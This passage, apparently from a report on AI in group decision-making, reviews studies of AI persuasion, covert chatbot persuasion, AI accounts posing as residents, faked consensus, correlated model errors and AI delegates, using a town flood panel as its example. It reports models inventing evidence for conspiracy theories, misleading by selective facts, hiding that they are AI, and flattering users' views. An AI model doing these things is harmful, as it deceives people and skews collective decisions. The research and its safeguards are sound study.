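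Personalization added less than half a point, although many people had expected it to be the main danger. Keeping members' personal details from an AI would therefore do little to make it less persuasive, but may be sensible for other reasons.

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Some techniques from political campaigning, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, were less effective than simply instructing the model to be persuasive.

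Models that made more claims also made more false ones. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. But the false claims were probably a side effect rather than the reason people changed their minds, because a model told to make up information made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

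After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. A conversation that moved a panel member by ten points would leave a shift of about four points a month later. If the panel voted the same week, much more of the shift would remain.

### The contest with human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and the AI then held text conversations with members of the public. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

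| Persuader | Persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed them the AI's instructions and what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with 54% more checkable claims. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, and their improvement could have been due to chance.

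The AI lost this advantage and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to a similar length and speed to theirs. Without those limits, it answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate money. On average, it got them to give Save the Children 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years.

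People were poor at noticing when a persuader's facts were wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A panel therefore can't rely on its members, however alert and well-meaning, to notice a bad argument as they read it.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The extra willingness to donate had disappeared after about four and a half months.

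### What a length limit would do in a discussion

These results suggest that a panel that lets an AI argue in its meetings should limit it to writing no more than a person would. The limits in the experiment cut the AI's checkable claims by two-thirds, from about 37 per conversation to about 12, but reduced its persuasive effect by only 4.2 points, or about 30%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the first dozen claims, and an AI under such a limit is still as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater.

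The experiment limited length and speed together, so it doesn't show which limit mattered more. It also tested conversations between two people, and nobody has yet tried the limits in a group. In a meeting, the AI's total word count would matter as well as the length of each message. An AI that posted 50 words every 90 seconds would add 2,000 words in an hour, while eight members sharing that hour would each have much less time to speak. A better limit would be a fixed number of claims per meeting, perhaps three, each with a source, so that members could check them all before they vote.

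A limit on the shared AI would not affect members' private conversations with AI. If ten members each consult an AI at home and each hears 12 claims, the panel may have heard as many as 120 in total, most of them known to only one member and challenged by nobody.

People who talked to the slower, briefer AI also felt they had learned less, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A panel that consults an AI for information could therefore allow long answers in written material that members have days to check, and limit the AI's speed and length only in live discussion.

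### Does the truth have an advantage?

If people found true arguments more convincing than false ones, a debate between honest and dishonest AIs would tend to correct itself. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested that premise with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

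On average, GPT-4o was about as persuasive when it argued for a conspiracy theory as when it argued against one. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The standard version, which had safeguards, was nearly as effective, at 11.9 and 12.9 points. One participant who was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behavior became 99% confident after the AI invented evidence for it. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered that person's confidence to 10%.

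Corrections generally worked well. People who heard a false case and then a correction ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start. However, the researchers knew exactly which claims were false and corrected them within minutes. A flood panel may not learn that a claim about another town's wall was false until after it votes.

The truth had an advantage on two other measures. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favor. People were also more careful about what they would tell others. The share who said they would post publicly in support of a theory fell by 24 points after the AI argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after the AI argued for it. If panel members are similarly cautious, they may be less willing to repeat a doubtful claim in front of colleagues than to let it influence a private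 vote, which is a reason to ask them to state the facts behind their preferences aloud.

The researchers also told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Explicitly false claims fell from 23% to 6% of its case for the conspiracy theories, and its effect on belief fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective, at 11.0 points. Part of the improvement came from the 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it started listing accurate facts.

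In the other 85%, the model was still about 64% as effective as usual at promoting a theory. It chose suggestive facts and left out the context, a practice known as paltering. Checking the claims one at a time would turn up no errors, just as it would with an evidence file that leaves out the towns where walls failed.

Whether a model will mislead people on request also depends on who made it. Four leading models from early 2026 were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the conspiracy theory in at least 88% of conversations and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers have since replaced all four models, so a panel should test the one it plans to use, for example by asking it to argue for a claim about the river that the panel knows is false.

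An instruction to be accurate takes one sentence and seems well worth adding to any AI the panel sets up. It has no effect on an AI that somebody else has set up, and it helps little with disputes that aren't about facts, such as whether the farms or the riverside homes deserve more protection.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Nearly all of these results come from people who agreed to discuss a particular topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states. Participants spent a month getting comfortable with it by using it for tasks like planning trips. Then, for eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular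 government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fit naturally into the conversation.

This covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. At the end of the study, some participants who had used an ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The covert effect was equivalent to 1 percentage point of support for a $1,500 monthly payment, and the overt effect to 21 points.

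One reason for the difference is that the topic seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, but by the end 40% of the covert group had still not encountered the topic.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. Among people who heard the covert argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. The covert mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Some of the effect had probably worn off by the final survey. When an opening for the topic had come up in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimate for those who heard the argument was 0.14, although this group may have differed from the rest.

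Even this mild persuasion annoyed some people. Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that pushed harder could expect to lose more users.

Velez and colleagues conclude that the usual experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into a political discussion. That is reasonable for everyday use, but the experiment can also be read as confirming how persuasive AI is once a conversation starts, since the overt effect appeared among people recruited the same way and using the same platform. On this second reading, the covert version was weak because the researchers didn't control the topic and had told the chatbot to be restrained. They acknowledge that a company could have a larger effect by training a model to persuade or by feeding it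 biased sources. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which people's views should be easy to change, and they paid participants to keep using the chatbot.

### The dispute over real-world effects

Other writers have looked for AI persuasion in actual campaigns and found little. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that experiments test persuasion under the easiest conditions, with volunteers who have already agreed to pay attention. One US campaign that used AI to text voters in the 2026 midterm elections reported that 1.7% replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 10,000 people would produce 170 replies and 17 to 34 of these long conversations.

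Tadepalli also points out that campaigns in those elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, mostly for Republicans, who then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement isn't a conversation and many other things affect an election. But it does count against the idea that AI gave one side a large and obvious advantage.

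Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, agrees that the difficult part is getting people's attention. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but not transformative. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, likewise thinks AI's lead over professionals probably doesn't hold outside the lab, but stresses how little anyone knows about how persuasive current AI is.

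Campaigns are still experimenting with AI text messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day, sometimes to change voters' minds and sometimes just to record what they care about. Response rates could rise if people get used to talking with a campaign this way, or fall if they get tired of it.

### Why a panel may resemble the overt case

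The skeptics' best argument, that AI has trouble getting people to listen, doesn't apply to a panel. Its members have a duty to think about the flood, so they will all spend time on the topic, probably hours. If the panel gives them a chatbot to help them prepare, they will ask it detailed questions and read its answers closely. In everyday use, by contrast, an analysis of US conversations with Claude in September 2026 found that only about 0.5% were about elections or voting.

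A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to this situation than either of their main comparisons. Before the eight weeks began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either gave a balanced account or emphasized the benefits. The slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Assigning people the topic was apparently enough for a fairly gentle slant to change their attitudes.

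Suppose the panel has 11 members and each independently has a 45% chance of voting for the wall. The wall then wins a majority 37% of the time. If an AI raised each member's chance by 1 percentage point, as in the covert case, the wall would win 39% of the time. If it raised each member's chance by 21 points, as in the overt case, the wall would win 87% of the time. A persuasive source that reaches every member can therefore change a group's decision much more than it changes any one member's opinion.

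That example probably overstates the danger for a real panel. Members know their town, have interests at stake and hear from each other, whereas most people in the experiment had probably given little thought to basic income. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about an issue, but it was still 5.4 points for fairly well-informed people, compared with 7.0 for less informed ones. Nobody has tested the danger directly by giving some panels a slanted assistant and others a balanced one, then comparing their decisions.

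### Participants who hide that they are AI

An AI that poses as a resident can persuade people in two further ways. It can claim experiences it never had, and it can pose as several residents, so that people count its view several times. To pass as human, it has to write at human length and speed, so it loses the advantage it had over the debaters. But its operator can make up for that by running 20 such AIs.

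The best-documented case took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. About 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or a background, and 65% appealed to personal experience. The researchers also used software to guess users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts and tailor some replies accordingly.

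Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers withdrew their paper. Some users had publicly credited the accounts with changing their minds, but without the original study's comparisons there is no reliable estimate of how persuasive the comments were. The accounts rarely posted more than once in the same discussion, so the case documents the use of invented identities but not the creation of fake majorities. An invented identity would be a problem for the flood panel even if it persuaded nobody directly, because a false report of a flooded basement on a particular street would go into the evidence file as an observation.

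People are bad at spotting undisclosed AI participants. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked on group tasks by text, some with AI teammates they had not been told about, and then judged who was human. They labeled 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the humans as AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The study found no small minority of skilled detectors. People were suspicious of teammates who replied quickly or sounded fluent or scripted, but these cues had little to do with who was an AI. Software could accurately distinguish the AI teammates from the humans using the conversations, but the AI agents had not been designed to evade it.

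Suppose 100 accounts take part in the panel's online discussion and ten of them are AI. If members reported every account they thought was AI, at those rates they would report about three of the AI accounts and 25 real residents. Letting members vote out suspicious accounts would do far more harm than good. The panel has to verify who people are before they join, for example with the codes it mailed to households for its survey.

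### Faking a majority

Agreement is good evidence only when it comes from people who judged independently. Readers can't tell from the posts whether 20 accounts belong to 20 independent people or to one person.

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) measured how agreement among AI agents affects people's opinions and confidence. Each of 127 participants discussed two questions in a group chat with three agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with them, and they became confident sooner. Opinions changed least when one agent disagreed and two took the participant's side. In a third version, the two supporting agents switched sides partway through, and people's confidence kept rising as the agents switched. On questions of value, the effects were smaller and less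 consistent.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of numbers, because three opposing agents also make more opposing arguments than one. The participants also apparently knew they were talking to AI, and some became more attached to their own view because they suspected that the agents were coordinating. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), earlier evidence on whether people conform to groups of AIs is mixed, and in one study people treated the AIs as search tools and didn't see their agreement as a sign of reliability. Hidden agents could have a stronger effect because readers would take them for independent people, but this is a guess that hasn't been tested directly.

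Hidden agents can also change what a group agrees on without arguing for anything. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people described an abstract shape to a series of random partners over 40 rounds, without knowing which were AI. When one participant in eight was an AI, the group agreed slightly more than an all-human group and mostly used terms that came from people. When one in three was an AI, agreement fell by 23%, yet the agents supplied 61% of the words in the group's final vocabulary. When three in four were AIs, agreement recovered, but people had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, writing about triangles and squares instead of the sitting rabbit that groups led by humans had seen.

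The agents influenced the group because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, so homogenization had the same effect as persuasion. The study used one kind of task with nothing at stake, and only three agents took part when agents made up one in eight of the group, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. But a few hidden accounts that all called the water meadow "unused land" could well get a flood panel to use the phrase too.

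People have also tried to fake public support. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that posted against US export controls on computer chips, and foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. He doubts that either changed many minds. Fake comments could have more effect on a town's comment page, because officials have to read them and may mistake 30 comments for a movement.

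Requiring AI participants to identify themselves would solve the counting problem, but it might not make them less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote every reply, but only some participants believed they were talking to an AI, while others believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and, as a result, changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. The topics were minor, such as the best time of day to exercise, and people may argue harder about their homes. Still, a chair who brings in an openly labeled AI could ask one member to respond to its arguments aloud.

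### Where exposure is highest

No experiment has compared the five stages directly, but the evidence suggests that the risk rises with a fixed topic, a long conversation with many claims, nobody present to object, and a decision soon afterward. The table applies these conditions to the flood panel.

| Stage | How AI could persuade members | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Through the options and wording it suggests, usually with little argument | Lower, though ideas may become more alike |
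| Gathering evidence | Through one-sided summaries, writing suggestions and fake residents' comments | High if anyone can comment without proving who they are |
| Inference | Through long private conversations about disputed questions | Highest, because other members don't hear the claims |
| Deliberation | Through arguments that reach every member at once | High online, and lower where members answer the AI and know each other |
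| Decision | Through a last private consultation before the vote | Low if members stop consulting AI beforehand, otherwise high because the effect is fresh |

Private preparation between reading the evidence and meeting to discuss it deserves the most attention. A member may spend an evening with a chatbot, hear three dozen claims and arrive at the meeting with a firm view. As with any other private search, the others won't know where that view came from unless the member hands in the conversation.

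## Combining judgments and taking the decision

At the last stage, the flood panel combines its members' judgments into one decision by averaging their estimates or counting their votes. Both methods work because one member's mistake can offset another's. Mistakes offset each other less when members have relied on the same AI, and a short formula gives how much less.

### How many independent opinions a group has

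Suppose n members each estimate how many homes a repeat flood would reach. Their errors have equal variance, and r is the correlation between any two members' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is then only as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of independent estimates in a group of n is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between members' errors. This follows from the variance of an average. If each estimate has variance σ², the average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each member's error overlaps with those of the n − 1 others. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same expression for the share of a group that votes correctly.

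Twelve members whose errors correlate at 0.1 count as 12 ÷ 2.1, or 5.7, independent members. At a correlation of 0.5, they count as 12 ÷ 6.5, or 1.8. If a typical member is off by 20 homes, the average of 12 estimates has a typical error of about 6 homes when the errors are independent, 8 when they correlate at 0.1, and 15 when they correlate at 0.5. The effective number of members can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, so adding members soon helps very little. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand residents would count as about two.

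The formula assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. It doesn't account for a model that always underestimates floods, because that error stays in the average no matter how many members the panel has. The panel also can't work out r from one set of estimates, since 12 similar answers may all be right. It needs a record of how far off members were on questions whose answers are now known.

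### A majority vote with one model behind it

Suppose 11 members vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right 75.3% of the time, by the arithmetic behind Condorcet's theorem.

Now suppose that on half the questions, chosen at random, every member adopts the answer of the same model, which is right 70% of the time. Each member's accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. But the panel's accuracy falls from 75.3% to 72.7%, because on those questions the majority answer is the model's answer, which is right only 70% of the time. Eleven independent members who were each right 65% of the time would have reached 85% as a panel.

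The model must therefore be right more than 75.3% of the time to improve the panel's accuracy, even though it only has to beat 60% to help each member. This threshold rises with the size of the group. A majority of 101 such members is right about 98% of the time, and few models could match that.

The bar applies only to the questions on which members defer. If each member were right just 52% of the time about hydrology, a majority vote of 11 members would be right about 55% of the time. The group would do much better by adopting the answers of a model that was right 70% of the time.

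The number of members who copy the model also matters. The table uses the original figures of 60% and 70% and covers questions on which some members copy the model and the rest judge alone.

| Members who copy the model | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.3% |
| 1 | 77.4% |
| 2 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 76.0% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 71.1% |
| 6 or more | 70.0% |

When one or two members copy the model, its better judgment replaces theirs, and the others can still outvote it. Once six members copy it, nobody else's vote matters. A panel could get most of the benefit by having one or two members consult the model while the rest vote without seeing its answer.

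### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some of that gap arises because one wrong option is usually more tempting than the others, to people as well as to models.

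Models from the same company made mistakes that were more alike, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that pattern has continued, newer models make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common. Brand names are also a poor guide to independence. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

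In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven companies. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

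Several remedies failed. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective number to 1.9. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it slightly. Of three more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, two closed at most 11% of the gap in any of four tests. The third closed 21% of it in one test but did worse than a simple majority in another.

People share errors too. Kohli estimated that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the comparison favors people, because the answer most of them gave was counted as correct, so a majority of them could never be wrong.

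Other tests found the same pattern in more practical tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models' predictions about shares counted as 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent. By the same formula, the three forecasting models whose errors Spiro found to correlate at 0.77 count as 1.2 independent forecasters.

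Many of the models in these tests are now well behind the frontier. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) includes much newer ones. Parikh asked 105 models from more than 20 developers to name one example from each of 96 categories, up to eight times each. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, whereas 31% of people name oak first. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all responses. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data, though that data came from American students around 2004.

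The census counts exact matches, so it avoids the dispute over similarity scores in research on whether models have the same ideas. But "oak" is a good answer when a model is asked to name a tree, so the census shows that models share habits, not that they share errors. Those habits still matter when a panel of models is asked to choose among several defensible options. If five models all recommend a flood wall, they may be giving their usual answer to questions about floods, as they do with trees.

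Shared habits can also affect people who apply to many organizations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Careful human readers would presumably have rejected some of those applicants too. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low has fewer chances of finding an employer who sees the mistake.

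### What a second model can add

Panels often use a second model to check the first. The check fails when both accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a share p of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept a given false claim is p² + r × p(1 − p).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%. Switching to a pair with a correlation of 0.26 would lower this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each accept only 15% of false claims would lower it more, to 6.8%.

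Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, observed something similar in 15 openly available models. They inferred each model's judgment of a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. When they read the activity differently, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. So a panel choosing a second model should look first for one that is accurate on the kind of question the panel is considering.

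The same study describes a check that can be done without knowing the right answer. Each model is asked, in separate conversations, whether a wall would raise the water level downstream and whether it would not. If a model answers yes to both, one of its answers must be wrong. The check misses a model that gets both questions wrong, and such a model is more convincing than one that contradicts itself.

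A panel can also treat disagreement between models as a reason to investigate. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but when at least one disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Agreement is a much weaker reason to stop investigating, because the models were wrong on one question in 11 even when they were unanimous.

### When models hear each other's answers

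Some systems let models discuss a question before one of them gives the final answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that last model resists bad advice. The model read the opinions of five others, some of which had instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer.

Most models withstood one or two wrong opinions out of five, but their accuracy collapsed when three were wrong. One model, Gemma 3 12B, fell below 10% accuracy when all five were wrong. A single wrong opinion lowered accuracy more when its argument was longer. Five honest opinions improved accuracy only slightly or not at all, which is unsurprising because in this part of the experiment the five models giving opinions were copies of the model receiving them.

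Following three advisers out of five would be sensible if they had judged independently. Three copies of one model provide little more information than one copy, but the model giving the final answer treated them as a real majority. The experiment used older models and deliberately planted wrong opinions. In practice, correlated errors can produce a wrong majority even when nobody plants wrong opinions. A panel should therefore collect each model's answer separately before any model sees the others' answers.

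Some willingness to yield helps when participants hold different information. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models played Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to identify hidden opponents by talking and voting. The more accommodating models won 54% to 57% of their games, and the more assertive ones won 40% to 51%. Each model played only 72 games, so the closest results from the two groups differ by just two wins. Accommodating models also seemed harder to catch when they played the hidden opponents, so a cooperative manner is poor evidence of good intentions.

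### People alone, AI alone, or both

The evidence up to 2024 on combining people with AI was discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did no better than whichever of the two was better alone, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalyzed the meta-analysis's 74 studies.

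AI can still help people when the two together do worse than the AI alone. For example, a person might be right 60% of the time, an AI 70% and the two together 66%. A council that must have a person sign the decision should compare how well that person does with and without AI. If the council could automate the task, it should also check whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

AI has improved so much since those experiments that it is now more often the better of the two. A study published in Science in April 2026 tested an OpenAI reasoning model on medical cases, including those of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and decisions about care. In one case, it correctly identified a history of lupus in a patient's records as the likely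 explanation for the illness.

Microsoft reported a larger gap in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking for information and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

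These large differences are hard to dismiss for the task Microsoft tested. But each physician worked alone, whereas a hospital would usually bring in specialists for such a case. The scores also don't measure how well a physician using the system would have done, or whether patients would have recovered faster. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

The system is one model playing a panel of five doctors. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the roles in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). One doctor lists the three most likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one reviews the work. In one case, a patient had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. An ordinary GPT-5 model focused on nerve problems and never found the cause. The five-role system found that the patient had had stomach surgery and ate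 little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

These roles make the model look for evidence it might otherwise skip. They don't vote, and five copies of a model would add little if they did. A single case doesn't show how much of the 83% came from the roles. Still, a flood panel with only one good model could copy the idea by asking it, in a separate conversation, for the facts that count most against the favored plan.

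The medical results apply best to decisions that have a right answer, as a diagnosis does. They are of little help in choosing between a wall and a meadow, because that choice depends partly on how the town weighs homes against farmland.

### Why people accept wrong answers

For a person and an AI to do better together than either alone, the person has to reject the AI's wrong answers and accept its right ones. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A panel member reviews the answers, corrects 5 of the 20 wrong ones, and replaces 8 of the right ones with wrong ones. The review lowers the score from 80 to 77.

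The member also accepted 15 wrong answers. Some of these are cases of overreliance, which means accepting output that the member's own judgment or a check would have rejected. Other errors may have been too obscure to catch. The member needs a sense of which answers to doubt. Telling people to be more skeptical doesn't necessarily help, because a member who doubts everything will correct more wrong answers but also overturn more right ones.

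An AI can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so its explanations alone may not help people judge when to trust it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found that explanations worked well only when people also got feedback, meaning they were later told the right answer. In studies with both, a person and an AI together tended to outperform whichever of them did better alone. In studies with explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than that, probably because feedback shows people when a convincing explanation came with a wrong answer.

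This evidence comes from comparing different studies, which may also have differed in other ways. The researchers call for experiments that vary feedback directly. If they are right, though, the 2024 average underestimates what people and AI can do together, because most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn.

A flood panel won't get timely feedback on its main decision, but it can practice. Staff could prepare 20 questions from the town's own records, such as how high the river rose in a certain year or which streets flooded. Each member would write an answer, read the AI's answer and explanation, write a final answer, and then see the correct one. The records should not be available online, since a model may have memorized published figures. Afterward, members could count how many of their changes improved their answers. They might find the AI reliable on insurance but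 poor on the town's drains.

Sycophancy makes overreliance worse, because when an AI echoes a member's view, its answer looks like a second opinion in favor of that view. Members should therefore not show the AI their first answers.

### Delegates that deliberate and vote for people

An AI can also take a person's place in the process. *Habermolt* reports on a public website where each user has an AI delegate. The delegate interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It regularly looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and may propose one itself. The software combines the rankings using the Schulze method, the Habermas Machine's voting rule.

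Delegates save users time and attention, because users don't have to attend a discussion or even know that it is happening. By May 2026, 159 delegates had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. A resident who works nights could be represented on a dozen town questions by giving one interview.

However, the delegates may not represent their users very well. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.745 versus 0.649 on a measure of similarity). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make a delegate's opinions more distinctive. Opinions were just as alike when users ran delegates on their own software, probably with a wider range of models. These results suggest that the models filled gaps in the notes with their own usual answers,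 although only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have had more distinctive views to begin with.

Users could correct their delegates, but only eight of the 91 users whose delegates ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The site sent a weekly email pointing out an action that might misrepresent the user. A correction changed what the delegate did next but not the opinions it had already submitted elsewhere.

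Misrepresentation does the most damage when the errors go in the same direction. Suppose delegates vote for 500 residents, of whom 240, or 48%, support the wall. If 10% of delegates on each side vote the wrong way, the wall loses 24 votes and gains 26, so the errors almost cancel and it ends up with 242 votes, or 48.4%. But if the model is biased toward walls, 10% of the opponents' delegates might vote for the wall while every supporter's delegate votes correctly. The wall then wins with 266 votes, or 53.2%. If 9% of the misrepresented residents noticed and corrected their delegates, the total would fall by only two or three votes.

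The group statements also had problems. When someone proposed a new statement, the software placed it in the middle of every existing delegate's ranking until the delegate next reviewed it, so the leading statement could depend partly on rankings that nobody had made. Winning statements tended to be vague. Two AI judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how ready they were to put into practice, where 2 meant a direction without specifics. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. But such scores are a weak basis for choosing a system, because the judges disagreed sharply about whether delegates would prefer this model's statements to those of a plain summary, with one putting the figure at 26% and the other at 87%.

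Delegates seem most useful for finding out which decisions a resident would want to take part in personally. A town could let them sort through 50 minor consultations and alert each resident to the two or three that matter most to them. For a decision as large as the flood plan, it would be worth interviewing each resident briefly on the topic and asking them to approve their delegate's opinion before it counts.

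### Who answers for the decision

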